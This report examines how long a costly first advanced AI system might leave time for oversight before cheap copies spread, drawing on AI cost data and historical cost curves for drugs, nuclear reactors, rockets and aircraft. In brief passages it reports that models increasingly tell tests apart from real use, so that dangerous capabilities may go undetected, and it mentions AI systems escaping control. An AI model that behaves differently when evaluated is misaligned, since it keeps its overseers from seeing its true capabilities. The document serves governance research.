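# From a first expensive AI system to cheap copies: how much time there is for oversight

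## Why would an expensive first AI system give time for oversight?

New technologies are often expensive at first, and few people own them until cheaper versions appear. Some AI safety researchers think advanced AI could follow the same course, and that the interval would be useful. Suppose a developer builds the first AI system that can do most skilled office work, or break into well-defended computer networks, but the system is very expensive to run. At first, a few organisations would run a small number of copies, so people would have some time to study the system, find its faults and prepare defences before cheap copies spread. This interval, the costly period, runs from the first system with a given capability to the point at which copies are cheap or widely held.

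By December 2020, the research group AI Impacts had listed the cost of the first human-level systems among its key questions. In February 2025, Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, offered a hopeful answer in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He wrote that if the first "human-level" systems cost more to run than the equivalent human labour, safety researchers could study them and world leaders could see them demonstrated before they transformed society. He thought high running costs were plausible because developers had begun to get better results by using more computing on each task.

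A developer has a limited stock of chips, so the more computing each copy of a system needs, the fewer copies the developer can run. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model could then run "millions" of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much computing, chips that could have run a million copies can run only ten thousand. That is still a large workforce, but if each copy also costs more than the person it could replace, few firms have a reason to buy its work, and the developer earns no profits to spend on renting chips for more copies.

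### Four kinds of cost

People tend to conflate several things when they talk about what a technology "costs". The hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir, which US regulators approved in December 2013, is a convenient example for distinguishing them.

Development is the one-off cost of obtaining a product in the first place. Gilead, which sells sofosbuvir, acquired the drug by buying Pharmasset for $11 billion in 2011, according to *Supplementary protection certificates and their impact on access to medicines in Europe*. Gilead's research spending is unknown.

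A maker produces the first unit of a product without practice, scale or cheap suppliers. Early market prices give a rough idea of how much more expensive early units can be. In *Minimum prices of generic hepatitis C direct acting antivirals fall below US$50*, Hill, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tracked Indian export records and found that the active ingredient of a hepatitis C drug sold for $10,100 a kilogram in January 2015. A 12-week course at the usual 400 milligrams a day takes about 34 grams, so the ingredient alone cost about $340. By 2018, they estimated that a whole generic cure could sell for less than $50, including packaging and a 26% profit margin.

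The unit cost is the cost of making each further unit. *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* puts the cost of producing a course of sofosbuvir at $68 to $136, when Gilead charged $84,000 for it in the United States. The cost of imitation is what a rival must spend to make its own version. For sofosbuvir this was low because the rival could skip the search for the molecule, and an Indian generic went on sale at $567 a course.

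Gilead's patents kept the price up in rich countries. Gilead licensed 11 Indian manufacturers to sell generic versions in 91 poorer countries. Although the drug was cheap to make, it remained inaccessible to the 73 million people with the virus who lived in countries the licence left out.

In AI, development corresponds to training, the one-off computation that creates a model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) estimates that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, cost about $43,000 to train. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a figure of at least $4.6 million for its successor, GPT-3, a year later. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights".

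Inference is the computation a model uses each time it does something, and its cost corresponds imperfectly to the cost of each further unit in manufacturing. Copying the model file costs almost nothing, so an extra working copy costs little more than the computing it uses. On the day training ends, the first copy and the thousandth need the same chips for the same time. Making a lot of a drug can lower its maker's costs, but the cost of running an AI falls mainly when someone finds a more efficient way to do the same work or when chips improve.

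Imitation corresponds to replication, which a rival can do in several ways. It can train its own model, which gets cheaper with time. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to have matched its performance for a tenth of the price. The rival can also use distillation, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". It can steal the weights, or download them if the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published its parameters for anyone to download and run on suitable hardware.

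### The price gap and the access gap

Sofosbuvir was cheap to make long before most patients could get it. An AI capability could likewise be cheap without being available, or the reverse, so how long it stays expensive and how long it stays unavailable need to be measured separately.

The price gap is the time until using an AI capability costs no more than a stated benchmark, usually a skilled human's wage for the same work. If an AI needs $500 of computing to do a job that a person does for $100, the price gap closes when the computing bill drops to $100. The access gap is the time until people outside the first developer's control can obtain the capability. Selling use of a model over the internet does not close the access gap, because the seller can still monitor customers, turn some away, or withdraw the model.

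| | Access gap open (the first developer controls the capability) | Access gap closed (outsiders can obtain it) |
|---|---|---|
| **Price gap open** (dearer than the benchmark) | A new system that its developer runs at great expense and keeps in-house | Downloadable but costly to run: an open-weight model that needs a great deal of computing |
| **Price gap closed** (no dearer than the benchmark) | Cheap but held by one company: a low-priced closed model such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | A small open-weight model that runs on an ordinary computer |

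Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million tokens (word fragments) by early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). A million tokens is several hundred thousand words, which a person would charge far more than ten cents to read or write. Google still keeps the weights, but this gives it control over only that one model. Other developers offered models of similar ability by then, so Google could no longer withhold the capability itself.

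It is harder to find a real case for the opposite corner. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing and expertise to run and adapt, which for now concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. This hurdle is slightly different, because an organisation must find the hardware before it can do its first task, but once many users share that hardware, the cost per task may be far below a wage. Strictly, a case belongs in this corner only if every task takes a vast amount of computing. Ord describes this possibility, in which someone who steals or downloads a model still has to pay most of the cost.

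An open price gap limits how much people use a capability, while an open access gap limits who uses it. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later and more cautious version of his argument, Ord (2025) adds that a thief may want only a few answers, such as information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and could afford heavy computing for those. High running costs therefore do little against a danger that takes one successful use, and protection depends almost entirely on limiting access. Running costs matter a great deal when the danger comes from numbers, such as millions of AI workers arriving in the same month.

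Running costs fall gradually, and anyone can track them, but an access gap can close in an afternoon if a developer publishes its model's weights or someone steals them. Nobody can then reopen the gap, because other people have copies. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the access gap for leading models has recently been short.

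### Following a fixed capability

Both clocks must time a fixed capability, meaning one level of ability followed over the years, rather than the frontier, which is whichever system is best at a given date.

Pilz and colleagues have a small model that makes the reason plain. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on computing for training. Hardware turns money into operations, at a rate that depends on the chips of the day, and algorithms turn operations into performance *p*, so that

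*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ stands for the hardware and *f*ₐ for the algorithms. Both functions improve with time. Hold *p* fixed, and the investment needed to reach it shrinks, which lets more people in; Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Hold *i* fixed, and the performance it buys goes up, which they call the performance effect. The same technical progress therefore spreads yesterday's capability and pushes the leaders on to a new one. One consequence is that the biggest spenders will probably meet any dangerous capability first, and that everyone else gets to it later.

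Running costs show the same split. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running models on standard tests in science, mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the newest models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. Someone who tracked only the best system would conclude that AI was getting more expensive and see no sign of the expensive period ending, even though any ability that had worried them a year earlier would now cost a fraction of its old price.

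In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between frontier and fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know how far the most advanced AI has progressed has a frontier target, and it can watch the few largest projects. A government that fears a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, has a fixed-capability target, which becomes easier for others to reach over time. She writes that a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

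Holding capability constant is difficult in practice. Researchers use a fixed test score instead, which can mislead. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in cost may be an artefact. A cheap model can match an expensive model's score some time before it can do the same real work.

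### What would have to be true

The idea helps only if the first system is expensive, the expensive period lasts long enough, people know it has begun, and they can do useful work before it ends.

It is uncertain whether the first system would be expensive. Ord notes that under the older approach of training ever larger models, one would have expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labour, so their owner could have used them at a profit from the first day. "Human-level" is also imprecise, since AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Ord therefore asks, for each job, whether the first system that does it better than people costs more or less than their wages.

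A costly first system does not guarantee a long interval. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the leaders' discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. They say that society's defences depend on how long it lasts. Toner calls the access side of this interval the "adaptation buffer" and accepts that it may turn out too short. She says this could happen without a new model if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

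People can also make little use of the interval if they don't know it has begun. A developer may use its extra computing internally, running a slow and expensive version of a model to train the next one. Ord warns that companies could then greatly improve their best systems without anyone outside knowing, and the public would first see the result when it was ready to deploy. Testing may not reveal the danger even to people with access. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

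Some of the oversight work is slow no matter how much the AI costs. Toner's example is overhauling security practices at the companies that run critical infrastructure. High running costs also hinder the people studying a system, as well as the people who might misuse it. Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. At that rate, a modest trial of 100 tasks costs $300,000, which a large developer can easily afford but most university groups cannot. Toner limits her case to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adapting as one goes would work against AI systems that escape control, because nobody has experience with machines more capable than their makers.

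## How fast have unit costs fallen from first unit to mass production?

How long a new system costs more than a worker depends on how much more it costs at the start and how quickly the cost of each additional unit falls. Researchers have good records of falling costs for several dozen older technologies, from transistors to beer. A machine that started at ten times a worker's wage would match that wage after a tenfold fall in cost. A fall of that size has typically taken four to five years for computer hardware and takes about three decades for a technology in the middle of the recorded range.

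### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran US aircraft production during the Second World War, published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. He proposed that the cost of building a given model in a given plant falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Write *c*(1) for the cost of the first unit and *x* for the number built so far. The latest unit then costs

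*c*(*x*) = *c*(1) · *x*⁻ᵇ,

where *b* sets how steep the fall is. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so the percentage fall for each doubling, which economists call the learning rate, is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, give Wright's original figure as 20%, which makes *b* about 0.32.

Suppose the first aircraft costs $10 million. At a 20% learning rate, the second costs $8 million, the fourth $6.4 million and the eighth $5.1 million. Reaching $1 million takes about 10.3 doublings of cumulative output, or roughly 1,300 aircraft. How long that takes depends on how fast the factory builds them. The tenfold fall takes about 10 years if cumulative output doubles every year, and about 27 years if it grows 30% a year.

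Small differences in the learning rate greatly change how much production must grow to cut costs. A tenfold fall in unit cost needs about 90 times the starting output at a 30% learning rate, but nearly 4 million times at 10%, an increase few products ever reach.

The starting point matters just as much. Going from the first aircraft to the second is one doubling, and so is going from the thousandth to the two-thousandth. A maker that starts with a single prototype gets a tenfold fall in cost by the 1,300th unit, but one that has already produced a million units must produce more than a billion to get the same fall. Costs should therefore fall fastest, in calendar time, at the beginning.

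Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out. Ford's Model T is close to that case, and *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that the car's cost followed Wright's law quite well for a period. Later researchers have applied the same formula to whole industries, in which dozens of firms change their designs all the time. This much looser use of the formula needed separate testing.

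### Does output or the calendar bring costs down?

The main rival to Wright's law takes no account of output. Gordon Moore, who went on to head the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for a more general pattern, in which the unit cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year:

*c*(*t*) = *c*(0) · e⁻ᵐᵗ,

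where *t* is the time in years and *m* is the yearly rate of decline.

Limiting the number of copies would prolong the expensive period only if Wright's law is right. Under that law, unit cost falls as more units are built, so building few or none keeps it high. Under Moore's law, the cost falls over time regardless of how many are built.

Most cost records fit both Wright's law and Moore's law. Sahal explained why in 1979. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate *g*, so that *x* = eᵍᵗ, then Wright's formula becomes *c* = *c*(1) · e⁻ᵇᵍᵗ, which is Moore's law with *m* = *bg*. In the aircraft example, a 20% learning rate and 30% growth make the cost fall by about 8% every year. That record would fit both laws perfectly, so an analyst could not use it to choose between them.

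*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) was the first large comparison of the formulas. It used cost and production records for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It tested six formulas by hindcasting, which meant fitting each one to the data up to a past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. The six were Wright's law, Moore's law, a formula based on annual output alone (pure economies of scale), a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, and two hybrids.

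Wright's law forecast costs best, with Moore's law close behind. Annual output alone did worse over short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience adds some predictive information. A hybrid of Wright and Moore fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They also confirmed Sahal's explanation, finding that cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case and that the measured value of *b* clustered tightly around *m*/*g*. Forecast errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas.

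*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found a similar result with a different error model. Wright's law did only slightly better, and when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount. Results this close cannot show that building more units makes them cheaper. Causation may also run the other way, because a falling price attracts buyers and so raises output.

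### Wartime factories

To tell the two laws apart, researchers need a case in which output surged and then stopped for reasons unrelated to cost. American weapons production in the Second World War nearly fits. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory", and orders rose and fell with military needs.

Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, was making 400 a month by September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even after the cut. If the current scale of production had caused the fall, labour per car should have risen again.

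Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime records and, in essence, fitted the same equation to each:

Δlog *c* = α + β · Δlog *Z*.

Here *Z* is cumulative output, β is the effect of experience, and α is the monthly change in cost that would have happened without further experience.

| Wartime records | Average fall per month | Learning rate, with the time trend separated out | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
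|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit: 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products, early and late in the war | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract price indices for branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Production experience and the passage of time thus contributed about equally to the fall in costs. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion. Buyers can speed up the fall by ordering more, and makers can slow it by limiting output, but neither controls more than about half of it.

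For military products in general, measured by their full cost, the learning rate was nearer 4% than Wright's 20%. Lafond and colleagues found the 20% rate in the labour records when they ignored the time trend, but labour hours are only part of a product's cost, and wartime plants were also installing machines that replaced workers. The labour records also come mostly from the aircraft industry, which was improving unusually fast. At a 4% learning rate, a tenfold fall in unit cost takes about 60 doublings, which would require more units than anyone could build.

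These estimates are rough. Each of the 523 products has only two cost figures. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears once each branch is allowed its own time trend, although the margin of error is so wide that the original estimate could still be correct. The researchers also had to guess how many units each industry had built before the war, and found that under plausible guesses the time trend could account for at most about 70% of the fall.

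Wartime plants also mostly mass-produced fixed designs, so the results are a weaker guide to products that change with every generation. They are an even weaker guide to AI, where any equivalent of factory experience must come from engineers learning to run models more efficiently.

### How long a tenfold fall took

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how well past rates of cost decline predict later ones, without examining the causes. Of 66 cost records, they kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant fall. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a steady average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate.

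Under this model, the expected squared error of a forecast made τ years ahead, from *m* past yearly changes, grows in proportion to τ + τ²/*m*. The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the average rate. Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 hindcasts, each from only five past changes, and errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts. The errors were about double the predicted size, however, and to match that, they had to let part of each year's shock carry over into the next.

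The resulting forecasts are useful but have wide margins of error. Solar modules had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year, which implies a 2.7-fold fall over a decade. Even with 33 years of data, a ten-year forecast from the formula is typically off by a factor of two in either direction. Faster-improving technologies were also more erratic, so the timing of the quickest cost falls is the hardest to predict. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

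To convert their yearly rates into the time for a tenfold fall, we divide 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, by the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost. The table below gives the results for several products, along with the wartime averages. It also lists the starting point of each record, because "first unit" can mean a prototype, a first sale or the first year with recorded figures.

| Product | What the record starts with | Fall in cost | Years for a tenfold fall | Source |
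|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing a human-sized genome | First year of data (2001) | About 24,000-fold in 12 years | 2.7 | Farmer and Lafond |
| Hard disk drives | First year of data | About 60,000-fold in 19 years | 4 | Farmer and Lafond |
| Transistors | First year of data | About 100 million-fold in 37 years | 4.6 | Farmer and Lafond |
| Solar modules, from 1956 | An early price, two years before the first practical use | $1,910 to $0.82 a watt in 57 years (2013 dollars) | 17 | Farmer and Lafond |
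| Solar modules, from 1980 | First year of the continuous record | About 27-fold in 33 years | 23 | Farmer and Lafond |
| Cars, United States | First year of data | About fivefold in 20 years | 29 (projected) | Farmer and Lafond |
| Wartime aircraft, ships and vehicles (labour hours only) | First month of data for each model or plant | 6.6% a month | 3 (projected) | Lafond and colleagues |
| Wartime military products (full unit cost) | An "early" wartime cost, or the start of production | 0.8% a month | 24 (projected) | Lafond and colleagues |

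The projected figures assume that unit costs kept falling at the average rate until they had dropped tenfold. The records are too short or patchy to show whether this happened.

None of these records begins with the actual first unit. The 1956 solar price is the closest, and starting from it shortens the average time for a tenfold fall from 23 years to 17. The genome figures start in 2001 and cover the cost of sequencing one more genome, so they leave out the one-off cost of the project that produced the first. The equivalent distinction for AI is between the cost of running a model and the cost of developing it.

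Only five of the 53 technologies had costs that fell fast enough for a tenfold drop in under seven years: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The next fastest, polyester fibre, would have needed about 19 years. The median technology's cost fell about 7% a year, a rate at which a tenfold drop takes 33 years. Electric cookers would have needed more than a century.

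Even in the fast group, costs fall much more slowly than the 5- to 10-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for AI. AI would therefore stay expensive for decades only if its costs fell as slowly as those of an average manufactured product, but it runs on hardware from the fast group.

The products in these records also change over time. A modern television is far better than an early one, and Farmer and Lafond could not correct for quality across so many products. The cost of a television of fixed quality fell faster than the recorded cost of a television. A fixed AI capability is comparable to a product of fixed quality, so the slow rates for consumer goods probably understate how quickly a given level of performance became affordable.

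### The years before mass production

Many technologies existed for a long time before anyone produced them in large numbers. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, measured this early phase for 16 technologies that make or use energy, including steam engines, bicycles, cars, nuclear plants and mobile phones. They measured from when a maker first sold a series of units instead of a one-off to when 2.5% of potential users had adopted the product.

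The early phase lasted 22 years on average. The shortest was 4 years, for fluid catalytic cracking, a method of refining oil, and the longest was 85, for stationary steam engines. Jet aircraft took 7 years, mobile phones 14, compact fluorescent bulbs 20 and cars 23. Recent technologies did not clearly get through this phase faster than old ones.

These durations depend heavily on the start and end dates chosen. For American cars, Bento and Wilson counted 23 years, from 1888 to 1911. The period would be 82 years if it started in 1873, when the inventor Bollé built his first steam vehicle, and ended in 1955, when cumulative engine capacity reached a tenth of its eventual level. Across all 16 technologies, the longest defensible estimates average 75 years, more than three times the central figure.

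An earlier study, *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies* (Wilson, 2012), used a different end point. It measured the time from the first commercial installation until new units reached a tenth of the largest unit size ever built. Coal power took about 50 years by this measure, against 9 years in the later study. Rich countries installed more than 775 coal-fired units in those 50 years. They reached the same point in hydroelectric power after 40 years and about 3,500 units, and nuclear power reached it after 10 years and 25 units.

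Engineers spent much of that time finding out what went wrong. Danish firms built small wind turbines for about two decades and solved the basic design problems. Vestas then raised the capacity of its largest machines from 0.7 to 3 megawatts between 1997 and 2002. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands tried to go straight to big turbines, and Wilson reports that this failed to build a lasting industry. Nuclear plants grew fivefold in size in the decade after the first commercial reactor, and the added complexity later helped raise their costs.

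Growth in machine size also makes cost curves harder to interpret. Wilson (2012) argues in a companion article, *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, that experience curves from periods of such growth combine savings from learning through practice with savings from building larger units. Anyone who attributes the whole fall in cost to learning will expect it to continue after the machines stop growing.

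Bento and Wilson found that the early phase averaged 17 years for ready substitutes, which slot into existing networks and habits, and 31 years for products that needed new infrastructure or new habits. The three large technologies that passed through this phase quickly (catalytic cracking, jets and nuclear power) all had wartime demand from military buyers who cared little about price. A high initial cost had no detectable effect on the phase's length, although only seven technologies had usable cost figures. These findings are suggestive at best, because the study covered 16 cases, sorted them subjectively into substitutes and non-substitutes, and used a lenient 80% confidence level.

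A 22-year early phase measures adoption, so it can include years when a product was already cheap but people were slow to adopt it because the roads or power lines it needed did not exist yet. AI that does office work over the internet looks much more like a ready substitute, since its customers already have the computers and networks it needs. It could also attract governments in a race with a rival, the kind of buyer that sped up jets and reactors.

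### What the records leave out

All these datasets over-represent successful technologies. Nagy and colleagues took every record they could find, but they required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, which excluded products that failed sooner. Bento and Wilson included only technologies that had reached the mass market, and they call for similar work on innovations that never did. Without that work, the average length of the early phase can't be used to estimate how many technologies never get past it.

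Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 technologies whose costs were not clearly falling, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. Putting them back lowers the median rate of cost decline only from about 7% a year to about 6%. Products that never entered a database cause a larger distortion, and nobody knows how many there are.

The sample was also not designed to represent new inventions, and more than half of its 53 technologies are industrial chemicals. The chemical records cover bulk materials in the decades after the Second World War, and they stop abruptly because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

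The bias towards successful products matters less for advanced AI than for an invention picked at random. Cheap copies are a concern only if the first system works and many people want it, which would make it a successful product too. Records of successful products are therefore a fair comparison, though they are not evidence that every expensive technology gets cheap.

A different gap in the records makes the fall from the first unit look too slow. Records usually begin when a product is already on sale, and research that Lafond and colleagues cite found significant technical progress before that point, when there was no production experience to learn from. Solar modules give an idea of how much of the fall the records can leave out. Their price fell about 2,300-fold between 1956 and 2013, but the continuous record starts in 1980 and covers only a 27-fold fall. The remaining fall, about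 85-fold, came in the first 24 years. That is tenfold every 12 or 13 years, nearly twice as fast as afterwards.

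## Why did some technologies stay expensive or get dearer?

Costs fell for most products in the historical records, but for a few they held steady for decades or rose. Anyone who expects advanced AI to stay expensive for long is in effect assuming that it will be one of these exceptions. Nuclear power got more expensive as countries built more of it. Space launch stayed expensive for about thirty years and then became much cheaper. Lockheed's L-1011 airliner got cheaper to build, then more expensive again in the same factories.

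### Nuclear power

Between the early 1970s and 2000, France built 58 pressurised-water reactors, which came to produce nearly 80% of its electricity. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, found that the last four cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt of capacity as the early ones, adjusted for inflation. Average construction time doubled, from 63 months to 126. Costs rose even though France had good conditions for making reactors cheaper through repetition. The reactors were all of one basic type, and a single state utility, EDF, ordered them in batches under stable rules.

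EDF had not published the cost of each reactor, so Grubler divided each year's construction spending among the reactors being built. He repeated this under 24 sets of assumptions and estimated increases of 3 to 4.2 times. Later estimates, based on better data, were lower. France's Court of Auditors published costs for pairs of reactors in 2012, and Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, adjusted them using engineering costs from EDF's records. They found a rise of about 2.4 times between reactors completed in 1980 and in 2000. Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, found that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type.

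French reactors became more expensive because their design kept changing. The first 34 followed a 900-megawatt design licensed from the American firm Westinghouse. EDF then moved to 1,300 megawatts, expecting bigger reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt, while French manufacturers replaced American components with their own. The last four had an entirely French design, which the national atomic agency wanted as proof of its technological leadership. More complicated building sites and technical faults cost more than the extra size saved. Grubler doubts that safety improvements contributed much to the increase, because they were never the main reason for the design changes.

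Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, argued that researchers had generalised too freely from France and the United States. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, and concluded that rising costs are not inherent in the technology, because costs rose less in most countries than in the United States and fell continuously in South Korea. The Breakthrough Institute points out in its summary that South Korea began by importing large, proven reactors, and that one company designs, builds, owns and runs all its plants.

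*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) rejected this. The dataset used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, and interest mounts up when a plant takes ten years to build. The Korean figures came from the country's own utility and were not independently audited. The early American decline came from small demonstration plants and a few fixed-price contracts that had little in common with later reactors. Costs since the 1970s had risen in almost every country in the dataset, and on that point the critics have the stronger case. But they accepted that nuclear power has no single worldwide cost trend and that each country's institutions matter, which was half of Lovering and colleagues' argument.

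China has since become a second exception, though a limited one. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs there had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level for two decades, while American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. They credit steady regulation, standard designs and Chinese suppliers, some of whose parts cost half as much as imports. In France, by contrast, EDF first expected its newest reactor, Flamanville 3, to cost about €2 a watt, but a correction by Liu and colleagues gives the auditors' 2025 figure as more than $10.

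The causes of rising nuclear costs are clearest for the United States. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 American plants and found that the cost per watt more than doubled with each doubling of installed capacity. Costs also rose within each of the four most widely built standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

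They then took one Westinghouse design that did not change between 1976 and 1987 and split its cost into 61 accounts. Indirect costs caused 72% of the increase. These are the costs of the organisation around the reactor, such as engineers' and planners' time, site supervision and temporary buildings. By the end of the period, crews building the containment, the steel and concrete shell that holds in radioactive material after an accident, were also installing about 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. According to interviews from the time, craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because tools and materials had not arrived, work areas were overcrowded or crews' schedules clashed.

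The cost of a nuclear reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase to safety inspection and procedures that interfered with work on site. That estimate is rough, and it covers only the containment building, whose direct costs are 3 to 4% of a plant's total. It also omits redesigns made partly for safety. A newer Westinghouse model, for example, cools itself in an emergency with less help from operators, but its steel shell is five times as thick. Safety therefore probably accounts for more than 30% of the increase, though far from all of it.

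### Space launch

From 1970 to 2000, the price of putting a kilogram into low orbit hardly changed. Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA, put the average at about $18,500 in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018). NASA had meant the Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, to lower the price by reusing the most expensive parts. Jones gives its cost as about $1.5 billion a flight, or $54,500 a kilogram. That figure divides the cost of the whole programme, including development, by the number of flights. NASA's figure of about $450 million a mission works out at roughly $16,000 a kilogram, which is still no real improvement on ordinary rockets.

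The Space Shuttle was reusable, but preparing it to fly again was slow. After each flight, technicians had to inspect and repair a complex vehicle with more than 20,000 heat-shield tiles, most of them individually shaped. NASA had planned dozens of flights a year but managed only 135 in thirty years, and never more than nine in one year. Each flight therefore accounted for a large share of the cost of a standing workforce.

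The fall came with the Falcon 9, a rocket from the private company SpaceX. By 2018 SpaceX advertised a launch for $62 million, which Jones converts to about $2,700 a kilogram, a sevenfold fall from the earlier average. The true figure is somewhat higher when the booster lands, because the rocket has to save fuel for the landing and can't carry the maximum load Jones assumes. Much of the early fall must have come from cheaper manufacturing, though people usually credit reuse. SpaceX was already advertising launches for less than $60 million in 2013, four years before it first reflew a booster. It made most of the rocket itself, and each Falcon 9 has ten engines of nearly the same design, so even a modest launch schedule kept an engine production line busy. Reuse later helped the Falcon 9 fly more than 130 times in 2024.

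### An airliner that got harder to build

Lockheed built 250 L-1011s between 1970 and 1984 and lost several billion dollars on them. For *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard obtained the labour hours for every plane. At first the hours followed Wright's law closely. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak at the 181st plane, which Lockheed finished in 1980.

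Airlines had cut their orders in the meantime, and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year over the whole production run. The company laid off workers when orders fell and had to train new ones when orders recovered. Union seniority rules made the disruption worse, because filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs.

Benkard's explanation is that a firm's experience wears away. He replaced the running total of units in Wright's law with a stock that shrinks each month:

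*E*ₜ = δ · *E*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₁,

where *E* is experience, *q* is the number of planes built in a month and δ is the share of experience that survives the month. The data gave δ = 0.96, so only 61% of the stock lasts a year. He also tested a strike, the speed of the production line and the burden of making several models at once, and none of them fitted the whole record as well.

If output is steady, this stock stops growing at *q*/(1 − δ), or 25 months' production, when each month's new planes merely replace what the firm forgets. At 42 planes a year, Lockheed would level off at about 88 planes' worth of experience, and at 4 a year, at about 8. Benkard estimates that hours fall by 35 to 40% for each doubling of retained experience, so a plane built at the slow rate would eventually need four to six times as much labour as one built at the fast rate. Under plain Wright's law, which has no forgetting,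 the slow producer would eventually reach the same low cost as the fast one.

New models also set Lockheed back. In 1978 it introduced a version with a shorter fuselage, and only about 70% of experience carried over between that version and the older ones. Ford's wartime armoured cars kept getting quicker to build after Ford cut production, but this doesn't rule out a 4% monthly loss of experience. The production run lasted about a year, and other improvements could easily mask the loss over so short a time.

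### Which explanations fit

One explanation is that complex or customised technologies get cheaper more slowly. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) compares 12 low-carbon technologies and attributes their different rates of cost decline to the complexity of the design and how much each unit must be customised. According to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, highly complex technologies are hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, so refining them is slow. Customisation limits how much of what a builder learns on one project applies to the next. Nuclear plants are both complex and heavily customised. The L-1011 came in four basic models, and Lockheed customised every plane for its buyer. The Shuttle was so complex that each flight involved repair work.

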